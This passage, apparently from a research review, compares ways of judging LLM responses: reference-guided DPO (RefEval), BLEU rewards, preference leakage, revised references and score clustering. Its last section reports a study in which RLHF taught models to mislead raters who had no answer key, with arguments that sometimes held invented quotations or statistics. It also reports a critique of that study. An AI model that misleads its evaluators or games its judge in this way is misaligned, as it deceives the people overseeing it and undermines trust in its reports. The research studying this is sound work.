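4. The same model acts as the judge and compares all ten pairs of its responses, with the reference in view.
5. The responses with the best and worst average results become the "chosen" and "rejected" halves of a training pair.
6. The model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

For each pair, DPO minimises

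−log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]).

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives a response, p₀ is that probability before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The reference answer does not appear in the formula, so at this stage it affects training only through the judge's choice of pairs.

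Shi and colleagues compared RefEval with a judge that had no reference and with three other ways of scoring the five responses. ROUGE counts the words and phrases a response shares with the reference, BERTScore compares the two texts using a language model's internal representations, and ArmoRM is a reward model trained on preference data. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a judge compares the trained model's responses with GPT-4's. AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for response length.

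| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO with a reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
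| Then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Averaged over the two models, RefEval beat the reference-free judge by 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain is less certain because each score has a margin of error of two to three points. RefEval also did about as well as ArmoRM without needing a separate set of preference labels.

### Better judgment or closer imitation

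Fine-tuning Llama on the references trained it to imitate DeepSeek-V3 and more than doubled its AlpacaEval score. But this fine-tuning can't explain RefEval's lead over the reference-free judge, because both runs started from the same fine-tuned model.

RefEval's lead over fine-tuning alone is much larger, at 19.2 points for Llama on AlpacaEval. But training with the reference-free judge accounts for 13.6 of those points, so most of the improvement came from preference training itself. Unlike fine-tuning, which shows the model only good responses, DPO also shows it which of its own responses to avoid.

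The remaining 5.6 points could come partly from imitation, since the judge in RefEval is instructed to favour responses that resemble DeepSeek's. ROUGE and BERTScore reward only resemblance, and both did worse than the reference-free judge in all four columns, so similar wording is not enough to explain the gain. But a judge may also notice similarities in structure, tone or level of detail that these metrics don't capture. Training with RefMatch, where the judge is asked only about similarity, would test this better.

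The results by task type offer some support for the idea that references improve the grader's judgment. For both models, references helped substantially on coding and maths, where they can expose a wrong answer. On creative tasks, the benefit was smaller for Qwen but still considerable for Llama.

Imitation and judgment are hard to separate because a good reference contains correct facts as well as a particular style. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) picked responses using BLEU, an old translation measure that counts phrases shared with a reference. With references from five models, BLEU agreed with human preferences on 74.2% of chat pairs, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer response. Strong reward models did only slightly better than BLEU.

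In one example, the user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The reference gave the figure as 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. One response shared the figure and the language labels, so BLEU scored it higher than a response with wrong figures. BLEU doesn't check facts, so this worked only because the reference was correct.

Chang and colleagues also used BLEU as a training reward. Human evaluators rated the resulting models about as highly as models trained with a reward model. BLEU agreed poorly with the reward models on maths, where the same answer can take many forms.

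### Whether the benchmarks share the preference

The final scores in Shi and colleagues' experiment come from two OpenAI models, an early GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and GPT-4o on Arena-Hard. If these graders give higher scores to answers written in the style of the references, a model can gain points by adopting that style without becoming more useful.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found such an effect on the same two benchmarks. They trained small "student" models on responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used these three "teacher" models as judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other student's teacher is, the average is 50%, and its teacher's preference for it is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The leakage score averages this preference over both students. It was between 18% and 37% for GPT-4o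 and Gemini, but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

In Shi and colleagues' main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references and OpenAI models graded the results, which avoids the most obvious form of this problem. The graders could still share some of DeepSeek's preferences, and developers rarely disclose what they train their models on.

A second experiment is more exposed to grader bias, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the references for Llama and GPT-4o again graded Arena-Hard. RefEval scored 58.3 there, compared with 41.7 for the reference-free judge, but on AlpacaEval it led by only 44.4 to 42.6. GPT-4o's preference for a related model's style might explain part of the Arena-Hard lead. However, a model fine-tuned directly on the same references should then have benefited too, and it scored only 40.7. Because the lead is hard to explain, it is weak evidence that a weaker model's references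 work almost as well.

Arena-Hard ranks models much as people do. Li, Sun and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.967 with human votes on hard prompts. But a benchmark can rank models well overall and still overrate one that learned in training how to get high scores from a judge. Shi and colleagues used human labels to test the judges, but not to compare the trained models. Having people compare responses from the RefEval and reference-free models would be a more direct test.

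### References adapted to the response

A good response can score poorly because it differs from a fixed reference, as happened with reference summaries in fact checking. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this by making the reference from the response. A model revises the response to improve it, and the judge compares the original with the revised version. When there are two responses, the model revises one, chosen at random, and can borrow from the other.

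One task was to continue a story about a two-year-old cousin eating an apple. Human graders gave 3.8 out of 5 to a response that clumsily described someone dropping apples. GPT-4 gave it 1, both without a reference and with a human-written ending in which someone chokes on the apple. It gave 3 when the reference was a tidied version of the same response. Across the story test, GPT-4's rank correlation with human scores was 0.33 without a reference, 0.25 with a human-written reference and 0.35 with a revised version of the response as the reference.

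The next table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two responses was better.

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| Revised response | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-4's own answer, used as the reference, lowered accuracy on AlpacaFarm, which has many open-ended requests. It worked best on LLMBar, where Zhang and colleagues say an instruction usually has a single ideal response. The revised reference improved accuracy on all three datasets. Extra computation probably doesn't explain this, since a majority vote over three reference-free runs did worse on every dataset.

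The method's weakness is that the reviser may keep the response's mistakes. It is prompted to return the response unchanged if the response is "good enough". In one example, the task was to classify the words "Happy, Joyful". One of the two candidate responses was "Emotions", and so was the revised reference. The judge preferred that response, but people did too, so the identical reference did no harm in this case.

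But a reviser with outdated knowledge might improve the wording of the response "Jupiter has the most known moons" and leave the claim alone. The judge would then find that the response matches its reference. A reference written without seeing the response avoids this problem. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate correctness on LLMBar, the references scored 4.75 out of 5 and the responses about 3.2. That suggests the reviser fixes many errors, but the rating model could miss the same errors as the reviser.

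### Scores that cluster near the top

Judges can also score each response separately, and the scores can then be compared. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* that this works poorly without a reference. They had 12 judges score the preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. Preferred responses usually scored above 8, but some judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most responses look good in isolation.

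The clustering produces many ties. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave the two responses equal scores in about 27% of pairs on the ten-point scale and 42% on a five-point scale. Some ties may be fair, because the preferences came from GPT-4 and a rejected response can be nearly as good as the preferred one. Scores also changed between runs. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

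In preference training, when responses tie for best or worst, the choice of training pair is left to chance. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so a judge that gives 60% to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 9 would produce 8.4. Giving the judge a reference answer can also help. When Shi and colleagues had their 11 judges score responses separately, the scores matched people's preferences in 67.8% of pairs without a reference and 73.6% with one.

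### Human raters without a key

People who supply preferences for RLHF usually have no answer key either, and a confident tone can influence them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred more assertive responses, and that assertiveness distorted how they marked errors. A model trained on such preferences could learn to sound correct even when its answers are wrong.

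Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with 45 raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Some raters had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the correct answer, out of two, to a question about a long passage. They could read the passage and the model's argument but had no answer key. Others had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made the raters accept more wrong responses.

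| Task and reward | False acceptances before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A rater guessing between two possible answers would accept half of the wrong ones. The raters accepted slightly fewer than half before RLHF and clearly more than half afterwards, so the later arguments misled them. Some of these arguments contained invented quotations or statistics.

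However, the training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models for the passage questions were never given the passage. The model being trained was given such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from it. It therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive. The training code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

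Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning but again left out the text that had been missing, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or retrain in the other two settings.

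The original study therefore shows that people without a key can be badly misled, but it probably exaggerates how much ordinary RLHF adds to the problem. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and those models' wrong answers misled raters far less often, even though the raters still had no key.
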